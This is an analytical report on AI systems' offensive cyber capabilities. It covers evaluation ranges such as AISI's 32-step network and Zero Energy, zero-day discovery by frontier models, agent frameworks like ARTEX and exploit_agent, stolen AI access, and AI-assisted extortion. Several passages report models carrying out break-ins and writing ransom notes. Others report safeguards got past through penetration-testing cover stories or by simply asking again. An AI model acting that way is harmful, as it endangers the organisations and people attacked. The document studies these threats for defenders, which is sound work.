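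The ExploitGym score, by contrast, understates what the models can do. Epoch AI puts the highest achievable score at about 65%, because many of the flaws probably can't be used to run an attacker's code. GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% would then be about two thirds of what is possible. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored about 30%.

### Discovering unknown flaws

In most of these tests, testers tell the model about a flaw that someone else has already found. Criminals get more from a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix, because even companies that install every update are still exposed.

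Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, describing it as a leap in finding and exploiting flaws. It first gave the model to selected companies to help them secure their own software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. According to Epoch AI, 21 notable organisations then recorded serious flaws at a rate 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new types of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

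This is good evidence that the model finds real flaws, but it doesn't show that older models couldn't have found them. Companies had far more money to spend on searching, which could explain much of the rise. The startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than searching a whole program for it. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then reported one real, low-severity flaw in curl and four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools.

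Epoch AI judges that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance at writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Its advantage at finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. Both would also save a criminal time, since someone has to check every candidate flaw before relying on it. Anthropic's documentation describes the next version, Mythos 5, as only modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview.

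OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra found and used two zero-days that the testers hadn't known about during the test on recent V8 flaws. In assessments led by security experts, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It gained full administrator rights on a hardened operating system in a similar way. OpenAI concluded that Astra is its first model to meet the "Critical" level of its safety policy, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. These results come from a version with fewer restrictions than the one ordinary users get.

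Irregular tested the same model in cooperation with OpenAI but independently of its staff. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of FrontierCyber's easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found zero-days in widely used products. One, in a popular database system, let anyone with network access to a vulnerable server run commands on it. Another, in a common browser, worked only because the testers had switched off the sandbox, which normally keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer.

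Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges, and Irregular says the abilities it saw did not extend to fully hardened targets. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's successful attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. The results may differ because of the targets chosen or how much OpenAI's experts steered the work. The model finds serious flaws in widely used products, but the test results conflict on whether it can do so in the best-defended ones.

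### A 32-step corporate network

An attacker who found a flaw in a database would still need to take other steps to reach Brackwater's customer records. To test whether a model can chain such steps together, AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. Folkerts and colleagues used it in a 2026 paper. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range leaves out most of the work of choosing a target and getting in.

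AISI usually lets a model make ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, typically a little shorter than a word). The average progress and the number of full solves rose quickly during 2026:

| Model | Average step reached | Full solves in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April) | 22 | 3 |
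| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | – | 3 |
| GLM-5.2, open-weight (June) | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3, open-weight (July) | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models tested by July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

The last two rows come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with AISI. By then, four closed models (those available only through the developer's own service) had finished the range.

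Each model had only ten attempts, so small differences in these counts mean little. AISI first reported two full solves for GPT-5.5, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) noted, and later reported three. The rise from no solves to six or seven is too large to be luck. A small gain in reliability at each step can double the number of complete attacks, which helps explain why the rise was so fast. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model would need a success rate of about 96% on each step to finish three times in ten, and about 98% to finish six times in ten. These percentages are only illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry one.

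A full 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Twenty hours of an expert's time would cost far more. Neither model could finish the range, but Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so AISI expects a larger budget to bring better results. An incomplete run could still do damage in real life, since a thief who only wanted the files on the first few machines might have them by step 16.

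Irregular's CyScenarioBench also tests whole operations, using ten long scenarios in which the model has to plan and recover from its own mistakes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27% of the time. Epoch AI lists earlier scores of 36.7% for Mythos 5 and 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro is no longer Google's newest model, so its score is a poor guide to what the company's current models can do.

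### A network with no planted route

The Last Ones has a deliberately included route to full control of the network. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which has no such route, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive research. The company has separate login systems for its office, management and research systems, automated protection on its computers, and a dedicated machine for administrators. AISI told the models to obtain the credentials of the research system's main administrator account and gave no further guidance.

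On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models worked out how unfamiliar systems behaved, ran experiments on them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

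The attack cost $168 and took less than a day. That is within the money and time limits of OC1, the lowest level of RAND's scale of operational capacity, which allows up to $1,000 and several days. But AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test, and a hobbyist using the public versions would have to get past them.

Several features of the test also limit what it can show. A configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although they had no login. The testers turned off a Windows feature that helps protect stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud-based login service, which most organisations now use. On the other hand, the models had no internet access, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra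 solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and AISI thinks they could do more with better software around them or a person steering.

The configuration error matters most because it means that Zero Energy, like The Last Ones, provides little evidence of how easily a model could get into a company from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

### Defenders and friction

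Even a hardened simulation has no defenders. At a real company, security staff might see a strange login and disconnect the machine. In The Last Ones, a model can do things that would set off alarms at a real company and carry on without penalty. Anterola and colleagues call the simulation the best available public proxy for AI's ability to run a multi-step attack, but not a direct estimate of how often real crimes would succeed. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* makes a similar point about benchmarks in general.

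Getting better at breaking in apparently doesn't make a model better at hiding. In Irregular's tests of evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, even though GPT-6 Astra was more than twice as successful on real software. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which presents an open set of simulated networks from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, reports that AI agents could adapt malicious code to get past a computer's defences but left warning signs when the defences were active. The agents also struggled with long chains of steps after getting in, and their results varied a lot from run to run. Those results date from June, before the Astra models came out.

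An unreliable model is a bigger problem for an attacker in the real world than in a test. A model that completes one attack in ten needs ten attempts on average, which costs a researcher only money. A criminal who fails nine times at Brackwater gives the company nine chances to notice and close the way in. The criminal could instead try ten companies once each, so an unreliable tool is much more useful to someone who will take any victim than to someone who wants a particular one.

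Other evidence suggests that some real networks are vulnerable despite this objection. Zero Energy had many of the protections that The Last Ones lacked, and the Astra models got through them in every completed run. Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks Zero Energy's simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh also told organisations that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", break into some share of UK company networks on their own, but that the test doesn't show they could evade a capable security team. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym test got into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the test had gone wrong and nobody was using the agents to commit a crime.

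The objection is therefore strong for an organisation whose staff watch the network day and night, since none of these tests shows a model beating an alert human team. It is much weaker for a company like Brackwater, which may have one or two IT staff and nobody checking the alarms at weekends. Only actual cases can show how often criminals succeed against real organisations with these tools.

These tests also measure only what a model does alone. AISI did not test how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, which is known as uplift. An experienced hacker could take over at the steps where the model tends to fail, such as staying hidden, and might gain more than you would expect from the model's solo scores. A beginner might also gain a great deal, since they could complete hardly any of the 32 steps without help, but they would be less able to tell when the model had made a mistake.

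### How far behind open-weight models are

Developers can monitor a closed model and cut off users who misuse it. They lose that control with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and users can remove its safeguards. The time defenders have to prepare is therefore the delay between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model of similar skill.

AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed models on its cyber tests by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and by 4 to 7 months by mid-2026. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on short tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On the ranges, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from seven months earlier. The gap may be larger on long attacks because open models are worse at sustaining a plan, but AISI has only a few ranges and considers that evidence weaker.

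Kimi K3 narrowed the gap on The Last Ones, which it fully solved once, about three months after Mythos Preview first did. But it trailed badly at writing exploits. On ExploitBench it never ran its own code in 41 tries, while the most capable models did so in 20 of 41 on average. A criminal with Kimi K3 would probably get much further in a poorly maintained network full of known weaknesses than against up-to-date software.

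Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that a full run on the 32-step range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Offenders may not need to remove the safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during testing, and AISI got past DeepSeek's occasional refusals by asking again.

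GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, so a delay of four to six months would put an open-weight equivalent between January and March 2027. Haigh expects one sometime in 2027. An equivalent could take longer, because AISI measured the gap using open models that matched closed ones from before Mythos Preview. AISI warns that this doesn't show whether open models can repeat the larger jumps since then. An equivalent could also come sooner, because AISI sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working autonomously, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If that is right, open-weight developers could close the gap without trying to build a hacking tool.

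## Automated break-ins against real organisations

The simulated networks in AISI's tests had no security staff, and nobody stood to gain by breaking into them. Reports that investigators have published since early 2025 show how attackers' use of AI in real break-ins has changed. Most of these reports describe attackers who were caught, so they are better evidence of what attackers can do with AI than of how often they succeed.

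### Degrees of autonomy

Reports of AI attacks use the word "autonomous" loosely. Attacks that run with nobody at the keyboard are decades old, since worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, were already spreading in the 1980s. But a worm repeats fixed instructions. The security company Resecurity, quoted in Security Affairs' *Cybercriminals Are Leveraging Autonomous AI Offensive Security Agents*, says AI agents differ because they adjust their strategy to the results of their earlier actions. It therefore helps to grade each attack by what people still had to do:

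| Degree | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Answers questions, writes code and messages | Carry out every step of the attack |
| Supervised | Carries out most steps with its own tools | Choose the targets and direct the work at important points |
| Delegated | Links several steps towards a goal and tries again when one fails | Set the goal, then mostly wait |
| Unattended | Also picks the weakness or the victim, and attacks without approval | Build the system, pay for it and use what it steals |

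The degrees of automation describe who does the work, not how well it goes. An unattended attack can fail against every target, while a skilled hacker with an AI assistant may succeed against most.

### From chatbots to agents

In January 2025 the Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, reported that government-backed groups linked to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were using Google's Gemini model to fix code, research software flaws and help develop tools. Google's *AI risk and resilience* describes AI at this stage as mainly a productivity multiplier. The groups worked faster, but they largely failed to get past the model's safeguards or gain new kinds of attack.

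By November 2025, Google had found malicious programs that use a language model while they run, for example to disguise their own code from security software. That month Anthropic reported that hackers it suspected of working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 technology firms, banks, chemical companies and government agencies, and had broken into several. According to Newsmax's *Foreign Spies Deploying AI in Cyberattacks* (2025), Anthropic said that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and called it the first documented case of such a spying operation. The operation belongs at the supervised level.

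The 10% to 20% of the work that people did may have included the hardest decisions, because much of a break-in is routine scanning and sorting, which takes hours but little judgment. The figure also comes from Anthropic, which was reporting on its own product. But if it is right, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many attacks.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published three months later in February 2026, was more cautious. It described one China-based group that used Gemini several days a week throughout its operations, but said no government-backed group had achieved a breakthrough that fundamentally changed the threat. Google had seen one tool advertised to criminals as offering autonomous agents, but had no evidence that anyone had used them in a real attack. This doesn't quite contradict Anthropic's report, because the Claude Code campaign could have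 been highly automated without using any new technique. The difference between the reports also suggests that each AI company mainly sees misuse of its own models.

The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI. Several criminal groups had planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit let an attacker who had a valid password bypass two-factor authentication in a popular web-based tool for managing computers. Google worked with the tool's maker to disrupt the plan and may have prevented the attack.

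Google has "high confidence" that AI helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, although it doesn't believe the criminals used Gemini. The script had long, textbook-style explanatory comments, one of which gave the flaw an invented severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google's argument that a model found it is indirect. The flaw was a mistaken assumption by the programmer about whom to trust, and models are better at spotting that sort of error than the usual scanning tools, which look for crashes. People planned the campaign, so AI at most assisted them, though its help was unusually valuable.

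In a theft that Google investigated in the second quarter of 2026, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of instructions for agents, and stole thousands of other organisations' login credentials in under six hours. The agents ran the scanning, fixed problems and kept changing the internet addresses they used without a person stepping in, which makes this a delegated attack. When Google described the case in September, it said it had not yet seen criminals run a fully autonomous attack from start to finish, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

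### How ARTEX divides the work

By then, some attackers no longer needed to build their own agents. In July 2026 a Chinese security engineer, whom the news site The Record identified as Li Puhua, released ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub. ARTEX is a tool for penetration testing, in which a company authorises someone to break into its systems to find weak points. Li said ARTEX was only for authorised tests, and denied responsibility for crimes others committed with it.

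ARTEX has no AI model of its own. The operator connects it to an outside model and types a goal in plain language, and six specialist agents turn the goal into commands, according to @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡*. Infosecurity Magazine explains that tools of this kind divide the attack chain among sub-agents. At Brackwater Tiles, the invented manufacturer, some agents might map the company's websites and try to get in, while others wait to search the internal network for customer records and ways to gain more access rights. When a step fails, the agents read the error and try something else.

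The main gain is that many agents can work at once and none has to pause for long to think. In one real intrusion, ARTEX carried out 27 operations in 23 seconds to find out what a stolen cloud account could do. In another, it tried to use its access to a database to take control of the machine the database ran on. Errors in that system's logs suggest that several sub-agents were pursuing the same aim and overwriting each other's work, but ARTEX rewrote its scripts after each failure and kept going.

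Li withdrew ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but this did little to stop the abuse. Modified copies and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO still circulate, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* notes that this figure doesn't show how many belonged to criminals. Some attackers also use similar tools such as Cairn and PentAGI.

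### The FBI alert of 13 November 2026

The FBI warned organisations about ARTEX on 13 November. It said various attackers had used the tool since at least August against organisations in the financial services, government, technology, defence, semiconductor, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and legal sectors. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, attackers in some intrusions went from choosing the target to gaining privileged access, meaning an administrator's powers or something close to them, in under three hours.

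Google's investigators found similar speeds in a campaign against companies in the United States and Europe. The attackers usually took about four hours to get from the first stolen account to deep access, and 15 minutes in the fastest case. These figures don't include the time they spent getting that account.

In one of the alert's two best-known cases, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* names the banks as Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana, and says that a Chinese-speaking attacker combined ARTEX with Claude Code agents.

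The other case involved ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that stores copies of other companies' data. IBTimes UK notes that the attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 "downstream tenants", the separate cloud accounts of the service's customers. Some reports mistakenly say that they gained access to all of these. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised accounts, or about 7% of the total. Microsoft attributed the campaign to Storm-0940, a hacking group that it considers aligned with the Chinese state. The attackers used stolen identities of trusted applications, so AI's contribution was to try thousands of accounts quickly with credentials they already had.

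Estimates of success can differ widely even for a single campaign. The security company CrowdStrike tracked a Chinese spying group, Vapor Panda, that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries. iAfrica reports that the group compromised at least nine, whereas The Vanguard USA reports breaches at about 140 in 11 days. These counts imply a success rate of either about 5% or up to 70%. They may define a breach differently, since getting into one forgotten website is much easier than taking over a company's network.

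The FBI also said that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on many targets at once. The published cases are poor evidence of such a large uplift for beginners, because most of the known users are state-linked spies or organised criminals, who already had skills. The closest thing to a test is a case in South Korea, where police arrested seven people suspected of stealing about 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX. That is a small group for so many victims, but without knowing how skilled they were, it is hard to say whether ARTEX replaced expertise or just saved experts' time.

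ARTEX attacks mostly belong at the delegated level. A person chooses the targets and the goal, and the agents work out the steps.

### Breaches at US agencies

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks, said in November that it had responded to numerous incidents involving tools like ARTEX. The incidents affected federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026).

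On Friday 4 December, the *New York Times* reported that US officials increasingly suspected hackers linked to China of several recent breaches, and that the attackers had used ARTEX. The breaches affected an unclassified CIA system for analysing public information, systems at the Department of Agriculture, and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, which police use to share information on warrants and background checks. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that an FBI public announcement the next day described AI-powered campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement, which had been under way since at least October with limited human involvement.

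US agencies have not publicly confirmed a Chinese role, and the FBI and CISA declined to comment on the New York Times report, according to *China-linked hackers behind AI-powered breaches at US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). A spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington rejected the allegations, saying that China cracks down on hacking under its laws and opposes the use of cybersecurity "to smear China". It is also unclear how deep the breaches went.

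The use of ARTEX in an attack is weak evidence of who was responsible. Anyone can get a copy, and Chinese spies, Korean thieves and extortion gangs have all apparently used it, so officials would need other evidence to attribute an attack to China. The AI model used is weak evidence too. The FBI found that attackers' copies of ARTEX most often ran on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, which showed no obvious safeguards when the operator described the work as penetration testing. That gives attackers in any country a reason to choose them.

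### Turning a security patch into an attack

On 16 November, three days after the FBI's alert, Google reported a system that needed even less work from its operator. When a software maker releases a fix, anyone can compare the old and new code, and the changes often reveal the flaw. Skilled attackers have long done this by hand, hoping to break in before everyone has installed the fix. The new system, exploit_agent, automatically monitored popular web applications, compared versions, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and launched it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws with no human involved, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*.

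The software makers had already fixed these flaws, unlike the zero-day in May. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* explains that models are especially good at exploiting such flaws because they can focus on a small set of material, such as two versions of the code and the release notes. Finding an unknown flaw takes a much wider search. An organisation that installs updates within hours is therefore much safer from exploit_agent than one that waits for its monthly maintenance weekend.

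Google found exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. The server held data stolen from victims and scripts for exploring a network after getting in, and traces on it suggested that the attacker was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. But as NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes, Google did not establish that any of the data was stolen using an exploit from the automated system, nor did it say how many organisations the attacker hit. The configuration file labelled the system a "pilot". The file's comments were in Russian, which Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* rightly treats as poor evidence of where the operator came from.

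Exploit_agent is a system meant to go from finding a flaw to launching an attack without human supervision. How well it worked is unknown, and there is reason to doubt that it worked well. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, probably written by AI. They did not work, and checking them wasted defenders' time. Bad exploits matter much less to an attacker who tests them automatically, since the system can discard a failure and try again.

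Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its report, which would be between February and May 2027.

### What the operator still decides

An earlier, less successful case shows most clearly how a person and an agent share the work. In May 2026 a Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai, China, used Telegram to direct an agent running on a DeepSeek model. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the agent's logs.

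The agent started with a known flaw in a program for building AI applications. It downloaded public attack code, found 84 installations online and identified one vulnerable target, but the attack failed because the target's settings did not allow it. The agent then gave up on that program without being told to. It looked at how widely people used ten other kinds of software, checked which recent flaws had public attack code, and chose a popular program for automating office tasks. About 25,000 copies were exposed in China. The agent sampled about 100, checked some 40 and found three with vulnerable versions, but none had the settings the attack needed. It scanned more than 50 others without success.

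Meanwhile the operator had better results with conventional methods. They took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. They also spent several days attacking a Malaysian government body, refining their method and later hiding their location. These successful campaigns used different flaws and targets from the failed AI attack, but they may also have involved AI. The operator had given OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, access to the folders where they developed exploits, though Unit 42 couldn't confirm how they used it. OpenAI said that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it linked to the campaign.

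The operator chose a model with few safeguards, switched off the tools' requests for permission, wrote some of the agent's special skills and set the first task. Unit 42 recovered no later instructions from that session, although there may have been some. Once the task began, the agent picked the software, the flaw and the victims, so the attack was unattended. It failed completely, and the attacks that succeeded were carried out by the operator, who also decided which target was worth days of work.

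Unit 42 argues that the agent only narrowly failed, since targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. That is true, but much of a hacker's skill is knowing which flaws work against enough real systems to be worth the trouble, and the person judged this better than the agent. Unit 42's claim that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting work in minutes looks exaggerated, since an experienced person with ordinary scripts could probably check 40 machines and compare ten products in a day or two.

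The agent also exposed the operator. When the operator sent it a command over Telegram, it started a file server in the wrong folder, which published the operator's attack scripts, target lists and passwords for AI services to the internet. The operator had been careful elsewhere, for instance by emptying folders of exploits after use, and would probably not have made this mistake when working by hand.

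### Speed, noise and familiar weaknesses

Google says that tools like ARTEX currently "trade stealth for velocity". They produce bursts of activity that no human could match and leave recognisable traces in code and file names. Irregular's evasion tests of GPT-6 Astra gave similar results. Defenders stopped a few of the real attacks that Google's investigators studied, either because security software kept the agents from spreading to other machines or because the stolen account had too few rights to be useful.

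Detection helps only if someone acts on it in time. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems told Help Net Security that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to shut down a working system can take an hour. Someone on duty would have time to make that decision during a four-hour attack, but not during a 15-minute one. At Brackwater, where nobody checks the alarms at weekends, even an attack that set off many alarms on a Saturday would go unnoticed until Monday.

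Most of the attacks rely on stolen passwords, unpatched systems and badly configured software. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, says that attackers are mostly exploiting known problems faster and at larger scale, rather than using groundbreaking methods (Hindustan Times, *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*). This suggests that AI has so far mainly increased the number of attacks and the range of targets, and has done less to raise the chance that any one attack works against a well-run organisation.

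Roth thinks the range of targets matters most. Skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable victims, so everyone else faced only crude automated scanning. Agents are cheap enough to examine a small company's old websites and home-made applications one by one, so a tile manufacturer that skilled hackers would have ignored can now be examined almost as closely as if one had targeted it. The FBI's alert supports this, saying that ARTEX is particularly effective against overlooked systems such as supplier portals and employee apps.

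Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection, which have a reason to make the threat sound large and new. Unit 42's report recommends Palo Alto Networks products by name, and Google sells security services and promotes its own AI as part of the solution. Other evidence comes from the Korean police, who made arrests, and from CISA, which responded to incidents itself.

The sample may also make attackers look clumsier than they are. Investigators learned about exploit_agent and the Zhuhai hacker because, in each case, a person or an AI agent left a server open to the internet. Google found a third operation the same way. An attacker who uses AI quietly and secures the server is much less likely to appear in a report, so these cases don't show how common careful attackers are.

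### Paying for attacks with stolen AI access

Running agents against thousands of targets takes a lot of computing power, and Google calls the cost of premium models and powerful computers one of the main barriers for attackers. Some attackers use cheap Chinese models, and others run their attacks at someone else's expense.

Companies usually connect to a commercial AI model with an API key, a secret code that works like a password. Programmers sometimes leave keys in public code or on badly protected servers, and a thief who finds one can use the model at the company's expense. Investigators call this "LLMjacking". A thief who breaks into a company's cloud account can also switch on AI services there. SecurityBrief US describes an intruder who got in with an exposed access code, turned on the AI services, set up computers to run them and asked for a higher limit on graphics chips.

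Google's investigators have seen thieves run up charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and of up to $1 million before the victim stopped the abuse. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardened network cost $168, so $100,000 would pay for nearly 600 such attacks if the attacker could get past the model's safeguards. Thieves also sell their access. Underground shops offer well-known models, including versions with their safeguards bypassed, for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens.

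Amazon described attackers using stolen keys for AI models to run agents that searched for more keys. Its decoy systems, which exist to attract attackers, recorded these searches between 3 October and 5 November. Amazon had only moderate confidence that ARTEX was the tool involved, and it could not verify what the agents claimed to have stolen from systems outside its view. But the third exposed server that Google found did hold more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services, in a dashboard that checked and organised them in real time.

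Attackers can also lose stolen access, because the owner or the AI company can cancel a key once they notice. One network of hijacked computers made millions of requests to a model in about 24 hours before its credentials stopped working. But an attacker may have finished before anyone cancels the key, and the requests appear in the AI company's records under the victim's name, which makes it harder for the developer of a closed model to cut off the right user.

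## Ransomware and data extortion

Criminals who break into a company's computers can make money through extortion, either with ransomware or just by threatening to publish stolen files. They usually demand cryptocurrency.

### Jobs in a ransomware business

Ransomware gangs rarely carry out every step of an attack themselves. Access sellers break into networks and sell the way in. Developers write the locking software and lend it to partners, called affiliates, for a share of the ransom. The affiliates spread it through the victim's network, and other people may negotiate the ransom and launder the money. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official now at the anti-ransomware company Halcyon, explained in Computer Weekly's *The 'year of AI'* (2026) that some groups have brands and customer service lines.

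| Job | What AI has done in real cases |
|---|---|
| Getting access | Helped one attacker compromise more than 600 firewalls |
| Writing the software | Built ransomware kits for a seller who apparently couldn't program them |
| Spreading through the network | Carried out the technical steps of one database attack, and apparently retried failed commands in an attack on schools |
| Negotiating | Read stolen accounts to set the ransom, and wrote the notes |
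| Cashing out | Very little; one model may have made up the payment address |

A Russian-speaking, financially motivated attacker used commercial AI services in a campaign against firewalls. Amazon's researchers saw the campaign reach 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026, according to the newsletter DCOD's *Cyberattaques : les 9 incidents majeurs du 24 fév 2026* (2026). The attacker targeted passwords and backups, which DCOD's *Cyberattaques : les 8 incidents majeurs du 3 mars 2026* (2026) describes as possible preparation for ransomware. Victims who can restore their files from backups have much less reason to pay a ransom.

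Kaiser said that posts about AI on dark web forums rose from 38 in December 2025 to nearly 1,500 in February 2026. The posts include advertisements and boasts, so they are a poor measure of how much criminals use AI. The label "AI ransomware" can also mislead. ZeroFox's *AI Ransomware Toolkit* (2026) describes a toolkit that repeatedly wrote malware and tested it against several security products. The toolkit's most AI-like part, a panel that maps a company's accounts and computers, reportedly contains no language model that reasons for itself.

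### Two cases from August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped steal passwords and move through networks, and copied bank details and medical records. The criminal threatened to publish the data rather than locking the victims' files. Demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000 in Bitcoin.

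Claude's role in the extortion itself was the newest element. It analysed stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, then wrote each victim a separate note that cited the victim's budget figures and the regulations it might have broken, and set a deadline of 48 to 72 hours. It also drew up "profit plans" with fallback options, such as selling the data or blackmailing the people named in it. Anthropic does not report how many victims paid.

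This criminal already had some experience, and had given Claude a file of preferred attack methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said one person had done what might otherwise have taken a team of sophisticated attackers, according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Anthropic apparently found the campaign through "ad hoc threat hunting", meaning that staff went looking for it. Its automatic checks had not stopped a month of break-ins, so other campaigns may have gone unnoticed.

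The second case involved a much less skilled seller, based in the UK, who had been advertising ransomware on dark web forums since at least January 2025. The basic program cost $400, a version with a control panel $800, and a tool for hiding programs from security software $1,200. Anthropic says the seller seemed unable to write the encryption or fix problems without Claude.

This is good evidence that a model can stand in for a programmer. It is weaker evidence of added harm, because Anthropic describes the code and the advertisements but no buyers or victims. Affiliates could already use proven ransomware from an established gang, so the seller may have gained a lot from AI while the customers gained very little.

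### Software that consults a model while it runs

Claude wrote that seller's ransomware in advance, but a model can also write the code during an attack. In August 2025 the security company ESET reported a program it named PromptLock, which sent requests to an open-weight OpenAI model while running and then executed the scripts it returned. ESET had found the program on a public site for scanning suspicious files and saw no sign that anyone had used it against a victim. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their prototype, which they had uploaded during testing.

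A program like this appeals to criminals because it produces somewhat different code each time, and security software often recognises ransomware by its code. But it needs a model, and most office computers are too weak to run a good one. The program therefore has to contact a model elsewhere, and defenders can look for that traffic.

### JadePuffer

On 1 July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig reported what it called the first documented case of "agentic ransomware". According to *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), an AI agent entered through an unpatched program for building AI applications, searched that machine for passwords, and attacked a separate company server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and then whole databases, and left a ransom note. Sysdig has not named the victim.

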